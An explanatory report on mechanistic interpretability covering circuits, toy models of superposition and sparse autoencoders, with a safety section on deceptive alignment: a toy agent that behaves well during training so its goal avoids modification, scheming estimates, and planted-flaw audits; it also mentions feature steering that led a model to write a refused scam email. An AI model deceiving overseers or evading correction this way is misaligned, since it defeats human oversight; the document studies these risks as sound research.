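# How fast mechanistic interpretability is progressing, and how many more advances it needs to matter for AI safety

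## What is mechanistic interpretability, and when would it matter for safety?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts and how they interact. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task, which for a language model starts with predicting the next piece of a text. The people who run the network can look up every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

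Researchers in the field first studied networks that classify images, then turned to language models around 2021. Teams at companies, nonprofits and universities now work on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), for example, has authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere.

Much of the interest in mechanistic interpretability comes from worries about safety. One worry is that a capable model might behave well only while it is being tested, and behavioural tests show only what it does during the tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened relying on behaviour alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, which may tell you something but isn't dependable.

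### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text in layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of what Elhage and colleagues call the token's residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

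Two kinds of layer alternate along the way. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head does two separable things: it sets how much the current token draws on each earlier token, and it sets what to copy from them. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, the head adds to token $i$ the quantity

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

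Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are tables of weights that determine what the head reads and how it writes the result. A researcher can therefore study which tokens a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

The other kind, the MLP layers, process each token separately. They consist of neurons, typically four for every entry in the residual stream. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and applies a simple function to it (in the simplest version, negative sums become zero). It then adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by the result.

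A network's activations are the numbers it computes in this way while processing an input. After training, the weights stay the same across prompts, while the activations change with every token. Even GPT-3, a now-old model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and 175 billion weights to explain.

### Features, directions, probes and circuits

Researchers first need to find out what activations represent. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the current word naming an animal. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for features in directions as well as in single neurons. A direction is a combination of activations in fixed proportions, and a single neuron is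 the special case in which the combination includes only one activation.

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary model of three neurons. Suppose that when the model processes texts about cats, the three activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Treat that list as the cat direction. To see how far the activations on some new text point the same way, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, an operation called the dot product. If the new activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, the dot product is

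(0.9 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.35) = 0.86

If the activations are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the score is only 0.15. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first text counts as being about cats and the second does not. A direction with a cutoff is a simple probe, a classifier that reads one chosen property from a model's activations. It can go wrong when a very active neuron makes up for a quiet one. Activations of 0.3, 0 and 1.0 look rather unlike the cat average, but they score 0.59 and pass because the third is so high.

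Real probes use thousands of activations, and researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples instead of taking a plain average. A probe's accuracy depends on those examples, so one built from texts about pet cats may miss cats in a zoology paper. A probe also reveals little about how the model uses the information detected, so it does not explain a mechanism on its own. Interpretability teams still use probes heavily. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become a convert to this "really simple, really boring technique" because it works.

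To explain a mechanism, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced several circuits in an image classifier. In one, a car-detecting neuron responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. An explanation this detailed makes predictions that can be tested. For a group of curve-detecting neurons, the team set the weights by hand based on its explanation of how they work, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

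The best-known circuit in language models is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one attention head copies the identity of each token into the stream of the token after it, so the stream at "sat" records that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to "sat" because of that record and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The pair does the same with sequences of random tokens, so it applies a general rule rather than just recalling common phrases.

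The field began with the hope that this kind of explanation would extend to everything a network does. Olah and colleagues conjectured that networks consist of understandable features connected into understandable circuits, that similar features and circuits recur across networks, and that a model's behaviour could eventually be explained in terms of its circuits. Two years later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the eventual goal was to explain the largest language models, and gave safety as a reason.

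### Three bars for mattering

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda described a sliding scale of how useful interpretability could be for safety. He would call it reasonably useful if a large team could spend two years on one model and notice that its aims were not the ones its developers intended. Being able to tell within a day whether a model is deceptive would be more useful, and automated checks that other researchers could run on their own models would be more useful still.

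To meet the first bar, interpretability has to help people find and fix particular problems. One good case is enough to show that this is possible, even if the tools missed problems elsewhere. It is harder to show that the tools made a difference. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, but this doesn't show that they would have failed without the tools.

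Much of the field now aims to solve practical problems. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar move and now favours work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may catch less.

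The second bar is reliable detection of most problems, Amodei's wording for Anthropic's 2027 goal. He has in mind something like a medical scan, a routine check with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. "Reliably" and "most" refer to rates, so anecdotes aren't enough to show that a method meets this bar. Someone has to know how many problems a model had, how many the scan found, and how often it raised a false alarm. These are easy to count when researchers plant the flaws, but nobody has a full list of the flaws that arise on their own.

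The third bar is showing that a model is not deceiving its overseers, specifically through deceptive alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced this term for a model that has a different goal from the one its training rewards, but acts as if it shared the training goal to avoid being modified. In the paper's toy example, training rewards an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, while the agent's own goal is to reach corner B. The agent will run five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its own goal and can go to B in the other three.

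So the agent does best by behaving perfectly until training stops. For this to hold, the agent's goal must extend past the current update, it must have some understanding of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. How likely real training is to produce such a model is much disputed. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls this behaviour scheming and gives a subjective probability of about 25 per cent that it would arise if developers used baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

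A model can say false things without being deceptively aligned, and a tool that catches some lies does not clear the third bar. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* distinguishes best-case from worst-case understanding. Best-case understanding means picking some part of a model, such as an attention head, and explaining what it does. Worst-case understanding means being able to tell whether a property is present anywhere in the model. Detecting deceptive alignment requires worst-case understanding, because a deceptively aligned model might misbehave only in situations that its overseers cannot simulate, in which case no test input would expose it. Explaining most of the model's parts would not be enough, since the deception could be in the remaining parts or arise from how well-understood parts combine.

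There is no agreed figure for how sure anyone would need to be of stopping a catastrophic outcome. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" means a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so.

The bars are not strictly ordered. A test designed only for deception might clear the third bar but overlook ordinary faults, and a scan that finds most faults could miss deception, which a model would have reason to hide. Researchers also disagree about which bar the field has to reach. The *tech tree* post treats a form of worst-case understanding as necessary for transparency to solve alignment. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that imperfect tools are well worth having as one safeguard among several, at least for systems short of superintelligence. People can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree widely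 about how much more progress is needed, because they have different bars in mind.

### Counting advances and surprises

Estimating how many advances are missing requires a definition of one. A method or finding is a major advance if it makes a new class of questions answerable. The framework of Elhage and colleagues qualifies because it let researchers work out from the weights of a small transformer where a head attends and what it copies, when no comparable project existed for language models. Applying an existing method to a bigger model does not qualify by itself, however much labour it takes. Any count of past or future advances still involves judgement. For example, the framework dealt only with models of at most two layers, without MLP layers, so someone who cares only about commercial models could fairly object that it answered none of their questions.

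A surprise is a result that contradicts an expectation researchers had stated, preferably beforehand. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had expected "something quite messy" in their image classifier and found orderly structure, but they reported the expectation and the result in the same essay, so readers have to trust that they held the expectation beforehand.

Induction heads are a better documented case. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, meaning the ability to use earlier parts of the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this on 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They disabled chosen heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured how well the models picked up a task from ten worked examples.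 The heads that mattered most were a different type, function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. When the researchers disabled induction heads but spared the strongest function vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well as they did with randomly chosen heads disabled.

Even here, the size of the surprise is a matter of judgement. Olsson and colleagues had rated their own evidence for large models as only medium and correlational. They had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The result contradicts the 2022 hypothesis if in-context learning means learning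 a task from examples, which is the usual sense of the term, but it does much less to undermine the hypothesis under the original measure.

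## What did the toy models of superposition show?

Polysemantic neurons made it hard to explain networks circuit by circuit. When such a neuron connects strongly to a later one, researchers cannot tell from the connection which of its features the later neuron uses. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested a cause they called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. (A layer with 500 activations has 500 dimensions.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that networks do this, so in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) they built networks small enough to check.

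In a space with $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ directions can all be at right angles to each other. If they only need to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Two such directions have a dot product close to zero, so a network that reads off one feature picks up only a faint false signal, called interference, from each of the others. Researchers used the toy models to find out when this interference is worth tolerating.

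### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check an explanation against, so Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic data with known features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the value of one feature. A feature is active with probability $p$, taking a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A small $p$ makes the features sparse, as many real features seem to be. For example, most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

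The network squeezes the $n$ features into a smaller number of activations, $m$, and then tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column $W_i$ is the direction that the network uses for feature $i$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^T$ takes its dot product with each feature's direction, much as a probe would. The network then adds a learned constant $b_i$, the bias, to each result, and the function ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

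$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, so a mistake on an important feature costs more.

In the simplest demonstration, the network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features are dense, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is active 20 per cent of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 per cent, it stores all five, arranged in a pentagon.

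None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear version of the network, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network gives more features a direction of full length. The second is the loss from interference between features. In a linear network, this loss always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature once every dimension is in use, so the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and ignoring the rest.

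With the ReLU, suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with a value of 1. The second sum becomes

$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

If two feature directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative, so the ReLU sets the false signal to zero and the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. This protection fails when several features are active at once, so it is very important that features are sparse and seldom active together.

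### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features, each active with probability $p$, and a single dimension to store them in.

One option is to dedicate the dimension to the first feature, with weights $W = [1, 0]$. The network then recovers that feature perfectly and learns nothing about the other. Its best guess for the missing feature is the average value, $p/2$, which it can output by setting the bias. The expected squared error is the feature's variance. Since the average of $x^2$ is $p/3$, this comes to

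$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. Now $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is zero, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. The same holds the other way round. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, however, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The total squared error is always twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is 1/6, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected loss is

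$$p^2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{p^2}{3}$$

The two losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, or about 0.57, and overlap gives the lower loss when the features are rarer than that. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.031 with a dedicated dimension and about 0.003 with overlap. At $p = 0.01$, the loss with a dedicated dimension is 99 times the loss with overlap.

Whether overlap reduces the loss also depends on how important each feature is. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, the loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$ when the model ignores the second and $(1+I)p^2/6$ when the two overlap. A feature a tenth as important as its neighbour is worth storing this way only if $p$ is below 0.16. Above that, the harm to the more important feature outweighs the gain from storing the other.

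These figures compare fixed weights, and training can improve on them a little. For instance, weights slightly larger than 1 and −1 slightly reduce the loss from overlap when $p$ is near 4/7. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found another arrangement when he solved the two-feature case without bias terms, in a comment published with the paper. Both weights are about 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each of them. In the equal case, this also gives a loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$, while dedicating the dimension gives $p/3$ if there is no bias to supply the average. Averaging therefore gives the lowest loss when both features are common and important. This arrangement was missing from the original analysis, even though the network has only two weights.

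### Sharp changes and regular shapes

The arithmetic suggests that a network should switch abruptly between strategies at $p = 4/7$, where the two loss curves cross and the better choice jumps from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, -1]$. To test this in training, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, training ten networks for each combination. The results fell into distinct regions, in which the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or made the two features share it. The team called the sudden switches phase changes, by analogy with water freezing. However, McGrath's solution shows that some of the boundaries are gradual, which explains a blurry patch where the regions meet.

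Bigger toy networks stored features in a surprisingly regular way. In one experiment, the team trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at one half over a wide range instead of falling smoothly, because the networks were storing features in opposite pairs.

To look at features individually, the team defined the dimensionality of feature $i$, the fraction of a dimension that it gets to itself:

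$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

$\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. For a feature in an opposite pair, $D_i$ is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle the directions are 120 degrees apart and have dot products of −1/2, so $D_i$ is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The features clustered at fractions like these, each of which corresponds to a shape:

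| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature | Any positive overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | No |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | No |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Yes |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Yes |

The last column helps explain why the networks stayed at one half for so long. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can avoid positive overlap with each other, and opposite pairs reach that limit. A network that packs features more tightly has to accept false signals that the ReLU alone does not remove. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is about how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to stay as far apart as possible.

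The shapes are most regular when all the features are alike. When the team made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it, and the other four features formed two opposite pairs.

Correlations between features also affected how the networks arranged them. When features tended to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals, the networks kept them at right angles if there was room. Otherwise, they pointed the features in similar directions or merged them into one. Features that never occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. This fits the two-feature calculation, in which overlap causes error only when both features are active.

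### Computing with overlapping features

So far the networks only stored features and read them back. A real MLP layer has to compute something new. For this reason Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1. One exact solution uses two neurons per feature, because

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

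With this design, 40 neurons can handle 20 features, but the team gave the networks 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron handled a single feature. When they were active 1 per cent of the time, some neurons were highly polysemantic (each handled a mixture of features), while others, mostly those for the most important features, still handled just one. At 0.1 per cent, every neuron was highly polysemantic, and the networks computed approximate absolute values using these neurons.

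The weights showed one way to do this. A neuron might take in feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2, then write to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2, so that each feature comes out at the right size. But when A is active, the neuron sends B's output a false signal four times as large as A, while B disturbs A's output by only a quarter of B's size. A second neuron suppresses B's output whenever A causes the large false signal, and the final ReLU removes what is left. A researcher therefore has to understand the second neuron to understand the first.

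Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would think it represented a single feature. Researchers had already noticed the same pattern in language models.

Absolute value is an unusually easy task because each output depends on only one feature. Later theory by Adler and Shavit, summarised in *Spectral Superposition* (2026), gives lower bounds for a broad class of harder tasks, such as checking whether pairs of features are both present. Computing $M$ outputs takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$ neurons and $M\log M$ weights. Storing features takes far less. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at a time, about $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover them, up to a constant factor. Ignoring constants, a million features with ten active would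 need roughly a hundred dimensions to store, while computing a million outputs would take at least a few thousand neurons and more than ten million weights. A network might therefore overlap features heavily where it passes information along and much less where it computes.

### From understanding the network to finding the features

The toy models offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons. When a network has fewer dimensions than features and each feature is rarely active, the efficient solution is to let features overlap, so a single neuron responds to several of them. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

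On this view, researchers who study a network's neurons directly are studying the wrong units. They have to recover the features before they can read the weights as connections between meaningful things. Even simple tools could mislead them, since a probe for deception might respond to an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the one for deception.

This became the standard view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the toy models as one reason researchers moved away from neurons, and note that few current tools are built on neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, writes that on this view a network is like a knot that must be unfolded before anyone can study it, but argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

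Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing every feature in a network would help with safety. Someone with a complete list could make statements about the whole network, including problems that nobody had thought to look for. That would be a large step towards the worst-case understanding that the third bar requires. For this reason, they counted any method that could list all the features as a solution to superposition.

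The researchers hoped to use the list of features to show that none of a model's deception features took part in certain circuits, such as the ones that choose what to tell the user. They did not expect to find a model with no deception features, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception to follow a novel or a court case. To rule out deception features in those circuits, they would need to identify the circuits as well as the features. They would also need to know that the list was complete, since a missing deception feature could be part of one of those circuits.

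The paper proposed several ways to get there, including training models without superposition. The team did this easily in the toy networks by adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations and accepting a higher loss. The sharp phase changes were encouraging because they implied that superposition could disappear altogether instead of just shrinking. In a language model, the increase in loss would probably be large, since so many of its features are rare. The team thought that mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, might limit this increase because they can add neurons with less extra computation.

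Another approach was to leave the model alone and work out its feature directions afterwards, by looking for a large set of directions such that any given activation pattern is the sum of a few of them. This doesn't harm the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for. The team also warned that the data for a large model might cover millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and that the set of features might have to be a thousand or more times larger than the set of neurons. Sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for several years afterwards, use this approach.

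Researchers could also combine the two approaches by training a model with somewhat less superposition and then decoding the rest. If training has found the best amount of overlap, a small reduction should barely affect the loss, because small changes near an optimum have little effect.

The toy models only just meet this report's definition of a major advance. They let researchers ask when a toy network will overlap its features and check the answer. They also gave researchers a programme for studying real models, but no method for carrying it out.

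### What the toy models left open

The basic results are solid for toy networks. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of them. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagrams looked quite different when it replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are no guide to real models.

Most of the clean results depend on features that are sparse and independent of one another. Real features are rarely independent. For example, a text that mentions cats is more likely than most to mention fur. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be uneven and said they were far from having a full theory of that case. They also could not measure how often a real model's features are active or how quickly their importance falls off, and these quantities determine the results in the toy networks. They thought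 that superposition itself, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, would probably carry over to real models, but they were much less sure about the geometry.

They did point to observations that fit. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, as one would expect if later layers detect rarer things. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore cannot determine how much superposition a model has.

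Whether superposition occurs may also depend on the part of the transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The storage experiments are more like the residual stream, and only the absolute-value task bears directly on whether neurons compute with overlapping features.

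A deeper assumption is that features are directions. The toy networks could not have tested this, because their input was a list of features and the equation $h = Wx$ gave each one a direction. An experiment in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) casts doubt on the assumption for language models. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one that steered the model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. This should not happen if a vector's direction always stands for one feature and its length for that feature's strength. However, Hewitt optimised the vector to have this effect, so the result does not tell us how often a model's own features behave this way.

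Findings from toy models can hold in large ones. Induction heads were discovered in toy models, and Nanda said in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* that he had since found them in a model with 70 billion weights. In the same interview, he called it a crucial mistake to build theories on toy models and never check them against real language models. Researchers were slow to make this check for interference. Until Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* in August 2026, almost four years after the toy models, they lacked even a small trained transformer in which they could pick out the weights that interference produces.

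## Did sparse autoencoders find the features that the toy models predicted?

Anthropic's team tried to train language models without superposition, one of the approaches the toy models had suggested, but abandoned the attempt. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that went as far as letting only one neuron be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but neurons could still be polysemantic.

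The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. The team concluded that no change of design would make every neuron in a language model respond to only one feature, and turned to decoding ordinary models with sparse autoencoders.

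### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions. The model itself stays as it is. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, takes the activations $x$ and computes how active each of its features is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$. Each feature has a direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the features' activity:

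$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $b_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the activity of every feature and so pushes most of them to zero on any given input. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. The penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

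The directions together form a dictionary. Researchers choose its size, usually many times the number of activations, but they don't specify what each direction should represent. After training, they try to work that out by reading the texts on which each direction is most active. They usually call the directions features, as if they were the model's own, but whether they are is disputed.

In a small example, a model has two activations and its SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all the constants are zero. If the activations are (−1.2, −1.6), the three dot products are −1.2, −1.6 and 2.0, and the ReLU sets the first two to zero. The decoder outputs 2.0 × (−0.6, −0.8), which equals the original activations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.2, all of it from the penalty.

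This works because only one feature is present. If the first and third features both have a value of 1, the activations are (0.4, −0.8). The encoder gives 0.4 for each feature, and the decoder outputs (0.16, −0.32), which is 60 per cent too small. As in the toy models, extra features fit only if they rarely occur together.

The penalty also influences which directions the SAE learns. Suppose the activations (1.2, 1.6) occur often. The dictionary above can express them as 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, a total activity of 2.8. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can express them with 2.0 of a single feature, so the penalty favors it. The loss is equally low whether the model has one feature in that direction or two separate features that often occur together. In the second case, the penalty has led the SAE to merge two features into one.

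### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They collected 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. In parallel, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues also used SAEs to get around superposition (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024).

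One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. No neuron is equivalent to this feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

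The team had picked this feature because it was easy to check. To judge typical features, one author rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The team also trained an SAE on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. That SAE found features for single tokens and little else that made sense, so the richer features must depend on what the transformer had learned.

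A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model, and many people doubted that the method would work on a large one. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to customers. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

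Some of the features were abstract. One responds to programming errors, including division by zero and misspelled variable names in Python, C or Scheme code, but not to the same misspellings in English sentences. When the team set this feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

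This technique, known as steering, produced the best-known results. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when a feature for the bridge was held at ten times its highest natural value. When a feature for addition was held at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as adding its inputs. Steering with a scam email feature led it to write an email it would normally refuse to write. These demonstrations show that changing a feature can change behaviour in the way its label suggests. They are weaker evidence about how the model uses the features in ordinary text, because the features never reach such extreme values there.

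In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, as reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero. This lets researchers choose the number of active features directly. It also avoids the underestimates of feature activity that the penalty causes.

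The OpenAI team also largely solved the engineering problem of dead features, meaning features that are never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They made up 65 per cent of the features in Anthropic's biggest SAE but only 7 per cent in OpenAI's. Within nine months, researchers had gone from applying SAEs to a model with 512 neurons to applying them to one of the most capable models in the world.

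### How much the dictionaries missed

One way to test an SAE is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the share of performance explained, which is how much of the model's advantage over a crude baseline survives the replacement. Bricken and colleagues used the model without its MLP layer's output as the baseline. Their dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's benefit, and their largest dictionary preserved 94.5 per cent.

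The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on a measure of this kind, but Gao and colleagues thought the figure misleading. The baseline was GPT-4 with its residual stream set to zero, which predicts text so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They proposed instead to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place. The result was 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, even though the team had replaced the activations at only one point in the model.

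Larger dictionaries reduced the reconstruction error, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls towards zero. One possible reason is that activations contain structure that is not a sum of a few directions. Larger models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Anthropic's dictionaries had gaps too. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the data. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought the features they had found were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list for the one layer they studied, and that finding every feature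 in every layer would take more compute than training the model had.

### Splitting and absorption

More compute would not settle which features are right, because larger dictionaries split one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary has a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and a larger one has many more. Similarly, one San Francisco feature in Anthropic's million-feature SAE becomes two in the middle-sized SAE and eleven in the largest.

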